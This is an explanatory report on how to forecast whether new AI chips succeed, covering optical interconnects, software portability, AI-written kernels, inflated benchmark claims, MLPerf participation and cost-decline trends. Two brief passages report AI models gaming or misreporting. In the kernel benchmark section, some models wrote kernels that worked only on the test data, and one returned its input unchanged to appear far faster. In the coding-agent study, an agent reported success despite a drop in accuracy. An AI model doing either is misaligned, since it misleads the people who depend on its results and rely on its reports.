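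AI created the demand for optical links between chips that share a large model, because copper cables work over only a few metres at current speeds. Since 2020, Google has connected as many as 4,096 TPUs with optical switches, which use tiny mirrors to redirect beams of light. Google reported that the optical parts accounted for less than 5 percent of the system's cost and 3 percent of its power. In March 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip. This shortens the electrical path and, according to Nvidia, cuts the power used for these connections by a factor of 3.5. That December the chipmaker Marvell agreed to pay at least $3.25 billion for Celestial AI, which makes optical links for AI chips.

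An optical link is a much easier product than an optical computer. Communications of the ACM points out that a link needs far fewer optical devices. Links also compete with copper lines, while optical computers compete with transistors. Miller wrote that light competes much more easily with copper, and that optical logic research during his years at Bell Labs had helped to show this.

For these reasons the outcome counts as redirected. AT&T and the later start-ups announced machines that would compute with light, but the technology found its large market in moving data between electronic processors. Optical links developed alongside AT&T's machine rather than from it, and Huang himself promoted both ideas. Goodman's contribution to *Perspectives on the '80s* traces proposals for optical connections inside computers back to 1979, when fibres were already succeeding in telephone networks. Huang's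 date of 1995 was probably much too early, since in 2010 Miller reported only that optical links had reached the connections between cabinets.

### The case for optical processors

Defenders of optical processors can cite the success of optical links in their favor. Converting between electricity and light has always been a major disadvantage for optical computers, but GPUs in a large cluster now have to do it too. McMahon suggests thinking of a processor in such a cluster as a device whose inputs and outputs are both light. An optical processor in that position might avoid some of the conversions.

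The other main argument for optical coprocessors is electricity supply. Peddie compares a 30-watt optical coprocessor with GPUs that use 700 to 1,000 watts, and expects data-centre operators to become interested when they would otherwise need a new substation. The coprocessor would multiply matrices, while a GPU beside it would still do the work that needs high precision or flexible programs. Some makers support PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use, but Peddie says that none has solved the software problem at scale.

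The boldest design he lists is the T100 from Neurophos, which aims for 300 to 350 trillion operations per watt. That would be more than 100 times the H100's efficiency at 8 bits, if the T100 figure is also for 8-bit operations. The chip will not ship until 2028. Neurophos plans to give it 768 gigabytes of the same kind of memory that GPUs use. It could save a great deal of energy in prefill, when the model processes the prompt, but memory bandwidth would limit it in decode, when the model generates the answer, just as it limits a GPU.

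## How much does existing software say about a new chip's chances?

The first of the six candidate signals was whether a new chip runs existing programs, which is easy to check. TrueNorth didn't in 2014. But CUDA also came without any machine learning software in 2006, and GPUs now do most of the world's AI computing.

### From a researcher's program to the chip

Most AI researchers write their programs with a framework, a collection of ready-made functions for building and training neural networks. PyTorch is the most popular, and Google makes two others, TensorFlow and JAX. A line of PyTorch that multiplies two matrices doesn't specify a chip. Several layers of software turn that line into instructions for the chip that will run it.

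PyTorch first looks up the multiplication in its list of operators, which are basic operations on blocks of numbers. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 900 entries in that list. For each operator, the chip needs a kernel, a short low-level program that divides the work among the arithmetic units and controls when data is fetched. Chipmakers tune the most important kernels by hand and collect them in libraries, such as Nvidia's cuBLAS for matrix multiplication. A compiler translates the remaining code into the chip's own instructions. It may also merge several operations into one kernel, so that intermediate results don't have to travel to memory and back.

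A researcher's program can stay much the same on a new chip if the maker supplies the compiler and the kernels, but supplying them takes a lot of work. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) lists 568 operators for MTIA, a chip Meta designed to run its recommendation models. *KernelEvolve* (2025), also from Meta, estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to tune one kernel for one type of chip. At that rate, 568 operators would take one person 22 to 87 years. The real figure is lower because many operators are simple, but new hardware every 12 to 18 months makes some of the tuning obsolete.

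A missing kernel can be a bigger problem than a slow one. Meta's advertising models use over 200 additional operators to prepare their data, and if the chip lacks one, another computer has to do that step. One model returned 99 percent of its answers within 61 milliseconds. When separate CPU servers prepared the data, that time rose to 97 milliseconds, just under Meta's limit of 100.

### The hardware lottery

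Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that the same dependence decides which research ideas succeed. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI method wins acceptance only when someone shows it working, which takes hardware and software that can run it at a useful size.
2. The tools of any period run some methods much better than others.
3. Makers choose which tools to build mainly for commercial reasons. A new chip takes two to three years and $30 to $80 million to develop, so they build for uses that already pay.
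4. Therefore a method can win because it suits the available tools, and a better one can lose because it does not.

Hooker's best example is the neural network. Researchers had its main training method by the 1960s and convolutional networks by the 1980s, but most of the field took neither seriously for decades. CPUs were slow at multiplying matrices, and the languages AI students learned, LISP and Prolog, were designed for logical rules. By Hooker's account, Google used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

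The example shows that a good idea can wait decades for hardware, but not that this happens often. We know that neural networks were a good idea because they eventually succeeded. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017, run reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs. Nobody knows whether better hardware would have made them succeed, and the same question applies to spiking networks. Hooker concedes that such questions are hard to answer.

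In a post for SIGARCH, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe the opposing view, that matrix multiplication won on merit because networks built on it kept improving with more data and computing power. They worry that a different method would never get a fair test, because people won't use unusual hardware until it has software, and developers won't write that software until the hardware has users.

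If researchers prefer methods that suit the machines they have, a chip that runs those methods has an advantage over one that needs new methods, even if the second chip is better designed. Forecasters can therefore use software support to predict whether a chip will be adopted, but not to judge how good it is.

In 2026, SemiAnalysis measured up to 50 percent more performance per dollar from Google's TPUs than from Nvidia's B200 and B300 when all the chips ran models at 8 bits. Nvidia kept the lead at 4 bits, which Google's TPUv7 could not use directly. Despite the TPUs' advantage at 8 bits, vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for running language models, concentrated their support for newly released models on Nvidia's chips.

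### What failed in 2023

*The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023), which Hooker co-wrote, measured how portable the frameworks were between chips. The team took about 65 functions from each framework: the 20 most used and a random sample of the rest. They ran the framework's own tests for each function on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU, and counted a function as failing if it failed any test.

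| Framework | Failed on the GPU | Failed on the TPU | Speed on the TPU compared with the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8 percent | 44 percent | All slower; 81 percent over 10 times slower |
| TensorFlow | 22 percent | 29 percent | 96 percent slower |
| JAX | 2 percent | 3 percent | 92 percent faster |

All three frameworks ran on the same chips, so most of the difference between them must come from software. Google had designed JAX with TPUs in mind, whereas PyTorch relied on a separate add-on to run on them. Even among PyTorch's 20 most used functions, 46 percent failed on the TPU. The most common cause of failure was that nobody had written the kernel.

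The failure rates are firmer evidence than the slowdowns, which probably exaggerate what users experienced. One PyTorch sorting function took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU, but the tests were very short, so compiling code and moving data took up a much larger share of the time than they would in a long training run.

The TPU was already doing a large share of the world's AI computing, but its main user, Google, wrote its programs in TensorFlow and JAX. A forecaster who looked only at PyTorch would have underrated the chip.

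### PyTorch on TPUs in 2026

PyTorch/XLA, which Google had offered since 2020, let PyTorch users run their programs on TPUs. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) lists its faults: users had to change their programs, compiling was very slow, and it could not run operations one at a time, as PyTorch normally does. Google and Meta started work on a replacement, TorchTPU, in mid-2025 and published its code on 20 October 2026. Users should now be able to move a program by changing little more than the word "cuda" to "tpu".

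Coverage improved quickly. *TorchTPU* (2026), a set of April conference slides, reports that 2,968 of 4,315 models (69 percent) from the public collection Hugging Face ran on a TPU in an automatic test. Another 289 needed operators that TorchTPU lacked, but only 14 operators were missing. By October TorchTPU supported about 450 operators and the team had tested the 5,000 most downloaded models, though Simpson gives no failure rate. She warns that a model designed around GPUs will not reach a TPU's top speed without further changes.

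*From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) compared the older PyTorch/XLA with the newer TorchTPU by using each to adapt GPT-2, a small language model, to a new task on the same TPU. The run took 2.44 hours with PyTorch/XLA and 1.98 hours with TorchTPU, against 3.68 hours on Nvidia's L4, a modest data-centre GPU. TorchTPU was 1.23 times as fast as PyTorch/XLA, although the two setups also used different versions of PyTorch. The share of time the TPU was busy rose far more, from 11 percent with PyTorch/XLA to 88 percent with TorchTPU, so that share is a poor guide to how much useful work a chip does.

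In the main experiment, the AI agent Claude Code moved ten PyTorch research projects from GPUs to TPUs, mainly with the older software. Eight still gave results that matched the original program or supported its paper's main claim. The agent cost between $2 and $23 per project, and a person had to step in 2.4 times on average. Of the 70 attempts, 53 failed, 26 of them without an error message. In a separate test on four TPU chips, a program finished normally and the agent reported success, but accuracy had dropped from 86.5 to 84.9 percent. Someone therefore still has to check the results, even though moving a program has become cheap.

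### Kernels written by AI

AI systems can also write the kernels, which make up much of a chipmaker's work. Hammond and colleagues' system, TritorX, wrote correct kernels for 481 of MTIA's 568 operators (85 percent), and those kernels passed more than 20,000 tests. TritorX doesn't try to make the kernels fast. One pass through the whole list takes a few hours. The system also works with a simulated chip, so a chipmaker could have much of its software ready before the first chips arrive.

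*KernelEvolve* (July 2026 version) reports that Meta's kernel-writing system produced correct kernels for all 160 operators tested on each of three hardware platforms. Meta uses the system for Nvidia and AMD GPUs as well as its own chips, and says it cuts kernel development from weeks to hours. AI models had not seen Meta's MTIA chip in training, but Meta could give the system detailed information about it.

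Without such help, results can be much worse on unfamiliar chips. Zang and colleagues asked AI agents to write kernels for 110 operators on six platforms, including several Chinese ones. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 92 percent right on Nvidia's chip and 83 to 96 percent on the others. It took up to twice as long on the others, and on one unnamed platform its kernels ran at less than a fifth of the standard versions' speed. Another agent, AutoKernel, got 87 percent right on Nvidia's chip but 25 percent on one from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX.

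Speed is harder to achieve than correctness, even on Nvidia's chips. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested kernels written by seven AI models against PyTorch's own. On the usual benchmark, kernels from the best model, GPT-5.5, were 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch's. But that benchmark ran PyTorch without a standard setting that speeds it up, and some of the models' kernels worked only on the test data. One of them returned its input unchanged and appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch's. After the team corrected both problems, GPT-5.5's kernels were only 0.88 times as fast as PyTorch's.

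Those models could not run their kernels and revise them. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes agents that could. They worked on RNGD, an AI chip from FuriosaAI whose programming language is new and has little documentation. In 12 days they made three kernels about 9.3 times as fast as the official versions. Each new kernel took at most 1.25 times as long as the chip needs just to read the model's weights, so little room for improvement remained, even if the official versions were poor. In *EdgeALM* (2026), an agent goes further and writes all the inference software for a custom chip from scratch.

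Missing software is therefore a weaker warning about a chip announced in late 2026 than about one announced ten years earlier. It is still a warning, because AI can improve Nvidia's kernels too and has been trained on far more code for Nvidia's chips than for anyone else's.

### Was the software there on the day?

| Hardware | Ran buyers' existing programs on the announcement date? | Software that came later | Outcome |
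|---|---|---|---|
| Optical computer, 1990 | No | None in general use | Redirected |
| GPU computing, 2006 | No, but programmers could use a form of C | Research programs by 2008; cuDNN in 2014 | Consequential |
| Memristor, 2008 | No chip to program | None in general use | Dead end so far |
| TrueNorth, 2014 | No; it needed a new language | A method for convolutional networks in 2016 | Dead end so far |
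| TPU, 2016 | Yes, Google's own | PyTorch/XLA in 2020; TorchTPU in 2026 | Consequential |
| Wafer-scale engine, 2019 | Some customers' programs, according to Cerebras | A cloud inference service in 2024 | Niche |

Checking for existing software would have correctly favoured the TPU and counted against TrueNorth. But it would have wrongly counted against CUDA, the most important case, and wrongly favoured Intel's Xeon Phi, which failed even though its cores ran the familiar x86 code. The optical computer and the memristor ran into hardware problems before software could make much difference.

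In 2006, asking who could write the missing software for CUDA was more useful than asking how much already existed. Anyone with a suitable games card could write it, and researchers had done so within three years. Google's engineers could write software for the TPU and had a strong reason to, because they needed to run their own services. TrueNorth was not for sale, so IBM and its partners had to write its software. Cerebras later avoided much of the problem by selling inference as a service, which lets customers send text to a model without programming the chip.

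### Does software bring sales, or follow them?

Programmers write for the chips that people already own, so good software may only show that a chip has already succeeded. Some dates support this. Nvidia released cuDNN two years after AlexNet made GPUs popular with researchers, and Anthropic announced its plans for TPUs a year before Google published TorchTPU's code. If good software always came after sales, forecasters couldn't use it to judge a chip on the day it was announced.

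Google evidently expects better PyTorch support to bring in customers for its TPUs. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported on TorchTPU while it was still an internal project to make TPUs work better with PyTorch. Google's *TorchTPU*, a post for developers, calls good PyTorch support crucial because so many potential users build their models with it. Amazon opened a public test of similar software for Trainium around the time Google released TorchTPU, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026). Both companies' spending shows that they believe this software will attract customers, but it doesn't prove that it will.

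Researchers preferred Nvidia to ATI, which sold to the same gamers but had no CUDA. That is better evidence, but it comes from only one pair of companies, and they differed in other ways too.

TorchTPU's release allows a cleaner test of whether software drives adoption, because it changed the software for PyTorch users while the chips stayed the same. JAX users already had good support. If software drives adoption, the number of PyTorch users on TPUs should grow faster after October 2026 than it did before, and faster than the number of JAX users. If PyTorch use was already rising just as quickly, Google probably released TorchTPU in response to demand. Total TPU sales would not be a useful measure, because a few enormous contracts dominate them.

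AI-written kernels will make software cheaper for every chipmaker, which will provide another test of whether a lack of software held Nvidia's rivals back. If it did, the rivals with better performance for the price should gain share. If they don't, the obstacle was probably something else, such as supply or the cost of switching.

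## Which performance figures at launch were informative?

The second candidate signal was whether someone had measured the chip's speed on work that buyers already do. A buyer needs to know this even if their programs already run on the chip. Most launch announcements give weaker figures, which this table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Figure | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Component count | Cerebras' 1.2 trillion transistors | How fast the chip does anything |
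| Peak operations per second | Groq's 1,000 trillion | Time spent waiting for data, and the precision used |
| Operations per watt | Intel's 15 trillion for Hala Point | Total speed, and often the power of the rest of the machine |
| Speed on a chosen task | TrueNorth finding cars in street video | Other tasks, and whether the rival ran a good program |
| Time to a fixed accuracy on a shared test | MLPerf training results | Price, and any job outside the test |
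| Cost of a real workload | Tokens per dollar from a chatbot model | Supply, future prices and the cost of switching |

A correct power figure can still mislead. *Survey of Machine Learning Accelerators* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2020) lists up to 0.275 watts for a TrueNorth chip but 44 watts for a TrueNorth system, which equals the maximum power of 160 chips.

Choosing a favorable task can produce an enormous speedup figure. Slashdot's *Cerebras' Wafer-Size Chip Is 10,000 Times Faster Than a GPU* repeats a VentureBeat headline about the CS-1. In the demonstration it describes, the CS-1 ran one simulation 200 times as fast as 16,384 cores of a supercomputer. That was a real achievement, but a buyer could not use it to judge how well the CS-1 would train a neural network.

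Even the cost of running a real workload is a range. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports tests of AI agents on InferenceX, a benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. With the model GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, Google's TPUv7 produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as three GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, depending on how quickly each user got an answer. Nvidia's chips were cheaper at 4 bits, with some loss of accuracy.

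### The hundredfold GPU claims

By 2010, many researchers had reported that a GPU ran a program 10 to 1,000 times as fast as a CPU. Lee, Kim and colleagues at Intel, which sold CPUs, checked these claims in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010). They chose 14 short calculations from fields such as finance, physics and databases. For each calculation, they tuned programs for Nvidia's GTX 280 GPU and Intel's four-core Core i7-960 CPU, or used the best existing versions.

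| Calculation | GPU speed-up in an earlier paper | Speed-up with both sides tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid simulation | 114 | 5.0 |
| Pricing stock options | 50 | 1.8 |
| Multiplying a mostly empty matrix by a list | 50 | 1.9 |
| Fourier transform | 40 | 3.0 |
| Histogram | 40 | 1.8 |
| Multiplying two full matrices | Not given | 3.9 |
| Sorting | Not given | 0.8 |

The geometric mean of all 14 results was 2.5. The ordinary average is higher, about 3.6, because single large results influence it more. The largest gain was 14.9, on detecting collisions between objects, where the GPU could use circuits built for graphics.

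Lee and colleagues attribute the earlier figures mainly to poor CPU baselines. Many researchers had compared a tuned GPU program with an untuned CPU program, and some had used a laptop processor. *Debunking the 100× GPU vs. CPU myth* (2010), a blog post about the paper, describes the same fault in another study. The blogger, who was thinking of entering the GPU market, tried to reproduce that study's "incredible results". Its researchers had used a basic version of a mathematical library, although a version tuned for their CPU was ten times as fast. The GPU's real advantage was again about 2.5 times.

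The blogger mrb rightly objected that Intel's paper compared a recent CPU with the GTX 280, a GPU that was two years old and two generations behind. Nvidia made a similar objection, according to TechSpot. But Intel's test favoured the GPU in one respect, by leaving out the time needed to move data to and from the card.

Computerworld reports that Nvidia also cited ten customers with gains of 100 times or more. Both companies could be right, because a customer who replaces an old, slow program with a carefully written GPU program may well see a gain that large, but much of it comes from the rewriting.

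For AI, the important row is the multiplication of two full matrices, where Intel measured a 3.9-fold gain. The gain was 2.8-fold for filtering images, which resembles the work of a convolutional network. Raina and colleagues' 2009 tests of neural networks on the same card suggested a tenfold gain after a sceptical correction, but Intel's results imply that even this was too high. A careful forecaster in 2010 would therefore have expected a GPU to train neural networks perhaps three or four times as fast as a good, well-programmed CPU.

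A fourfold speedup was enough to matter because it cuts a training run from four weeks to one, and the card cost a few hundred dollars. Researchers could use the card alongside their CPU, and they could add a second card, as AlexNet's makers did. They also had nothing better to buy. The average over 14 calculations understated the GPU's value for AI because it included some, such as sorting, that neural networks hardly need.

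A forecaster who correctly cut the claimed GPU speedup from 100 times to 2.5 times could still easily have misjudged how much GPUs would matter. Exaggeration is a poor reason to dismiss hardware, because makers exaggerate their successful products as well as their failures. After correcting a claim, the forecaster still has to judge whether the remaining gain on the job that matters is worth the price.

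### Peak and measured speed in 2021

Peak figures also made the GPU's lead look larger than it was. At peak, the GTX 280 could do nine times as many operations a second as the Core i7-960. But when multiplying matrices, the CPU reached 92 percent of its peak and the GPU only 39 percent, so the GPU's measured speed was 3.9 times the CPU's.

*AI Accelerator Survey and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2021), from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, made the same comparison for chips designed for AI. The team collected published speeds for standard image-recognition networks, multiplied images per second by the operations needed per image, and divided the result by the chip's peak operations per second.

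| Chip | Images per second | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Habana Goya | 15,433 | 62 percent |
| Nvidia V100 | 7,907 | 56 percent |
| Nvidia A100 | 38,010 | 24 percent |
| Nvidia T4 | 4,292 | 13 percent |
| Groq | 21,700 | 11 percent |
| Mythic M1108 | 900 | 10 percent |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 | 7,807 | 8 percent |

These shares of peak are rough, and ranking the chips by them means little. The survey's figures work out to about 4 billion operations per image, which counts each multiply-accumulate as one operation. Makers usually count it as two, so most of the shares should probably be about twice as high. But doubling them all would put the Goya and the V100 above 100 percent, which is impossible, so the peaks can't all have been calculated the same way.

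Images per second can be compared without agreeing on how to count operations. The survey's figures imply a peak of about 800 trillion operations a second for Groq's chip and 630 trillion for the A100, yet the A100 processed 75 percent more images a second. A buyer who went by peak speed would have picked the slower chip for this job. Groq's main advantage was answering single requests quickly, which the survey did not measure.

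A chip could succeed while delivering only a small share of its peak speed. Reuther and colleagues list Google's first TPU at 20 percent, averaged over Google's own programs. It succeeded because that fifth was still far more than its rivals delivered. Reuther and colleagues also found no link between a chip's share of peak and its type of technology, but they left out most neuromorphic and optical chips because the makers of the newest ones had released no peak speed or power figures.

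### MLPerf's rules

Companies and universities created MLPerf in 2018 so that buyers could compare AI hardware on the same tasks. Each test specifies a model, a dataset and a target accuracy, and the result is the time a system takes to reach that target (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019, *MLPerf Training Benchmark*). In one of the first seven tests, a network called ResNet-50 had to classify 74.9 percent of a set of photographs correctly.

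Requiring a target accuracy prevents the common trick of using larger batches to make a system look faster. A system can process more examples a second in larger batches, but the network then learns less from each example. ResNet-50 reached its target after 64 passes through the data with batches of about 4,000 pictures, but could need more than 80 with batches of 16,000. A maker that advertised only pictures per second would hide this extra computation, which is about 30 percent.

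In the closed division of MLPerf's training benchmark, entrants must train a mathematically equivalent model and may adjust only certain settings. In the open division, they can change the model and the training method but must use the same data and measure of quality. Entrants publish their code, and competitors check it. Because training time varies by chance, each entrant runs a test five or ten times, drops the fastest and slowest runs, and averages the rest. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* still puts the remaining uncertainty at roughly 2.5 percent for image tests and 5 percent for others. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes a companion test for finished models, with limits on response time.

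MLPerf also labels systems that nobody can buy yet. *Built for Speed* reports that Nvidia led the 2020 training results among products already on sale, but Google's forthcoming hardware scored higher.

The results list the number of chips instead of the cost, because Mattson and colleagues found no measure of cost or power that would suit rented, purchased and unfinished systems alike. In June 2026 Nvidia reported a record time of 2.02 minutes for a model with 671 billion weights, using 8,192 GPUs, or about 276 GPU-hours. The time alone does not show whether a rival could have done it more cheaply.

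Early scores can also understate a chip. Between the first two MLPerf rounds, six months apart, the best results for 16-chip systems improved by a factor of 1.3 on the same hardware, even though MLPerf had raised some accuracy targets.

### Who took part, and who stayed away

David Patterson, a Berkeley computer architect who helped create the MLPerf benchmark, advised buyers in 2020 to "Ask to see MLPerf scores!" New chips from Cerebras, Graphcore and others were then approaching the market, and he warned in *Faster Training and Inference* that some makers would avoid MLPerf and say their customers did not care about its programs.

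The table shows who entered the first four rounds of the training test and two recent ones.

| Round | Nvidia | Google | Graphcore | Cerebras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0.5 and v0.6, 2018–2019 | Yes | Yes | No | Chip not yet announced |
| v0.7, 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| v1.0, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| v5.1, November 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| v6.0, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

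In the next round, v6.1 in November 2026, Google (2026) published 10 results from a mix of its TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Only Nvidia's hardware had results on every test.

For the companies with the largest sales, absence from MLPerf was a poor predictor of whether their chips mattered. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) does not include Google among its 20 entrants, even though TPUs already provided nearly a fifth of the world's AI computing power. Amazon is missing from that list and from the 24 entrants MLCommons named in June 2026, although its Trainium chips matter. Anthropic, Trainium's largest user, can test the chips itself and does not need a public score.

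Graphcore did take part, and its score was a useful warning. SemiAnalysis responded to the 2021 results with an article titled *Graphcore Looks Like A Complete Failure In Machine Learning Training Performance*. The company's tiny revenue for 2022 came later. Reuther and colleagues report that Graphcore had advertised more than 1,000 trillion operations a second for a machine with four of its chips, a figure that gave no hint of a weak result.

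A good score was less reliable. Gwennap reports in *Hopper, Startups Debut MLPerf Scores* that a GPU from the Chinese start-up Biren was the only chip besides Nvidia's new H100 to beat the A100 in a 2022 inference round. US export controls that October disrupted the manufacture of Biren's chips, a risk no performance test could have revealed, and the company did not become a major supplier.

Cerebras is the best test of Patterson's rule because it knew MLPerf well. Its employee Andrew Hock co-wrote the 2019 paper. The newsletter 10 Years From Now called it "baffling" that a company worth $4 billion would not submit scores, and took this as a reason to doubt that the chip worked well. Cerebras said it put customers' problems ahead of benchmarks, which is close to the excuse Patterson had predicted.

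The sceptics were right about training. Cerebras sold few machines for that purpose, which was consistent with its missing scores. But those missing scores were evidence only about training, and the company later won large inference contracts without ever appearing in these training rounds. SemiAnalysis describes its speed of thousands of tokens a second for each user as "literally off the chart" of the chips in SemiAnalysis's own benchmark.

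Companies sometimes wait to join a benchmark until they expect to do well. Shan and colleagues recall that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a podcast that no rival was using the InferenceX benchmark to show what its chips could do. Six months later, Google had published results on it. A forecaster who had treated Google's absence as a sign of weakness would have had to reverse that judgement.

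### How a twofold gain becomes tenfold

Suppose a new chip is twice as fast as the best current rival when both run the same model at 8-bit precision in large batches. Its maker can still report a tenfold gain using only real measurements.

| Choice, each added to those above | New chip, answers per second | Rival, answers per second | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair comparison | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2 |
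| Use the rival's previous model | 20,000 | 6,000 | 3.3 |
| Run only the new chip at 4 bits | 30,000 | 6,000 | 5 |
| Use small batches | 24,000 | 2,400 | 10 |

In the last row, the new chip keeps 80 percent of its speed with small batches and the rival keeps 40 percent. Google measured almost the same percentages for its first TPU and a GPU when answers had to arrive within 7 milliseconds. Small batches are the right test for a service with such a deadline, but would mislead a buyer who processes documents overnight.

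The choice of software can matter just as much. TechPowerUp reports that Intel claimed its Xeon Phi processor trained neural networks 2.3 times as fast as Nvidia's Maxwell GPUs. Nvidia replied that Intel had used an old version of the benchmark, and that Maxwell was 30 percent faster than Xeon Phi with the latest version. If Nvidia was right, the software version alone changed the comparison threefold. Maxwell was also no longer Nvidia's newest design.

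A single launch can produce both kinds of number. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) claims that Nvidia's new system improves training performance by up to twofold and work per watt by more than tenfold when running AI agents. Both figures may be accurate, but only a buyer who runs agents and is short of electricity should plan around the tenfold gain.

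### Which figures separated the winners?

None of the performance figures were informative on the announcement date. Nvidia claimed a hundredfold improvement for GPUs and Google a tenfold improvement for the TPU, but neither named a rival or a test. IBM and Cerebras gave far more detail about TrueNorth and the wafer-scale engine, but it was mostly counts of neurons, transistors and cores, peak bandwidth or operations per watt, and the less successful chips looked better by those measures.

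The informative figures came after launch, from measurements of work that people needed done. Raina and colleagues published their tests of large neural networks 31 months after Nvidia's announcement, and Google published results from its own services about a year after announcing the TPU. For Cerebras, the informative figure was an outside firm's measurement of chatbot speed in 2024, five years after the launch and more than a year before the OpenAI contract.

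## How fast must a new chip improve to overtake the old ones?

A launch figure compares a new chip with the hardware on sale that day, but customers can't choose the new chip until they can buy it. By then, the incumbent's maker has often released something better. The fifth candidate signal, a lead large enough to outlast the likely delay, therefore calls for a calculation:

remaining lead = announced lead ÷ (incumbent's yearly improvement)^(years of delay)

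Suppose a start-up announces a chip that does ten times as much work per dollar as the best current GPU, but takes five years to deliver it. If GPU performance per dollar doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, or 1.41⁵ = 5.6 over five years. The chip's tenfold lead would then shrink to a factor of 10 ÷ 5.6 = 1.8 by the time it ships.

AI chips have recently improved faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on them bought 49 percent more peak performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Epoch measures performance by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a maker can't raise a chip's score just by quoting a lower precision.

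| Incumbent's yearly improvement | Tenfold lead after 2 years | Tenfold lead after 5 years | Lead gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 percent (low estimate) | 5.4 | 2.1 | 7.5 years |
| 41 percent (doubling every two years) | 5.0 | 1.8 | 6.7 years |
| 49 percent (central estimate) | 4.5 | 1.4 | 5.8 years |
| 66 percent (high estimate) | 3.6 | 0.8 | 4.5 years |

At the central rate, the start-up would launch with a 1.4-fold lead and lose it about nine months later unless it had a better chip ready. A rival has to improve as fast as the incumbent to keep a lead, and faster to catch up. A chip with a third of the GPU's performance per dollar would need to improve by about 86 percent a year to catch up in five years.

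The incumbent's progress is also uneven. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. An 18-month delay could therefore erase almost none of a rival's lead or more than half of it, depending on when the incumbent's next generation arrived.

### Trainium2's shrinking lead

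Amazon announced Trainium2, its second-generation AI chip, in November 2023. Epoch AI's figures show how Trainium2's lead in performance per dollar changed as Nvidia released new chips. The performance figures below are relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | Trainium2 | Nvidia's best chip | Trainium2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 4.19 | 0.89 (H100) | 4.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 4.26 | 1.72 (GB200) | 2.5 |
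| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 4.38 | 2.33 (GB300) | 1.9 |

With the 49 percent rate, the formula predicts that the lead would shrink from 4.7 to 2.3 over these 21 months. It actually shrank to 1.9, because Nvidia's best chip improved faster than the average purchase did. More than three-quarters of the spending on Trainium2 came in 2025, so Amazon bought most of these chips when the alternative was a Blackwell GPU, not an H100.

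The comparison favors Trainium2 because Epoch AI uses what Amazon pays its suppliers but what Nvidia charges its customers. Amazon does pay those two prices, so the comparison is fair for Amazon, but it does not show that Trainium2 is cheaper to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts Nvidia's gross margin on that Blackwell chip at about 80 percent, which implies a price of around $32,000. Nvidia could halve that price, immediately doubling the chip's performance per dollar, and still have a 60 percent margin. A forecaster who uses only the rate of technical progress will miss the risk of such a price cut.

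### Moore's law and Wright's law

To use the formula, a forecaster has to predict how fast the incumbent will improve. The two best-known rules for this are Moore's law, which ties progress to time, and Wright's law, which ties it to output.

Moore's law was originally a prediction about the number of transistors on a chip, which Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore expected to double every two years. Researchers now also use the name for the general idea that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

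cost after t years = starting cost × (1 − yearly fall)^t

Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed the other rule in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative output, the number of units ever made, doubles:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^(−w)

A larger w means faster learning. If cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of output, w is 0.32. A 1,024-fold rise in output is ten doublings, so it cuts the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of its starting level.

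Under Moore's law a company only has to wait for its costs to fall, while under Wright's law it has to make and sell more. But if output grows at a steady rate, both rules produce the same cost curve. AI chips are an example. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is 1.7 doublings a year. A 49 percent yearly gain in performance per dollar cuts the cost of a unit of computing by about a third. Moore's law and Wright's law fit these numbers equally well, with Wright's law implying that cost falls about 21 percent per doubling. The 21 percent is a rough estimate, because the capacity data omit most earlier chips and the prices include the makers' margins.

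### How well simple trends predict costs

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested such rules on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, transistors and DRAM. Each had 10 to 39 years of data on cost and output. The paper repeatedly fitted each rule to the data up to some past year, then compared its forecasts with what happened later.

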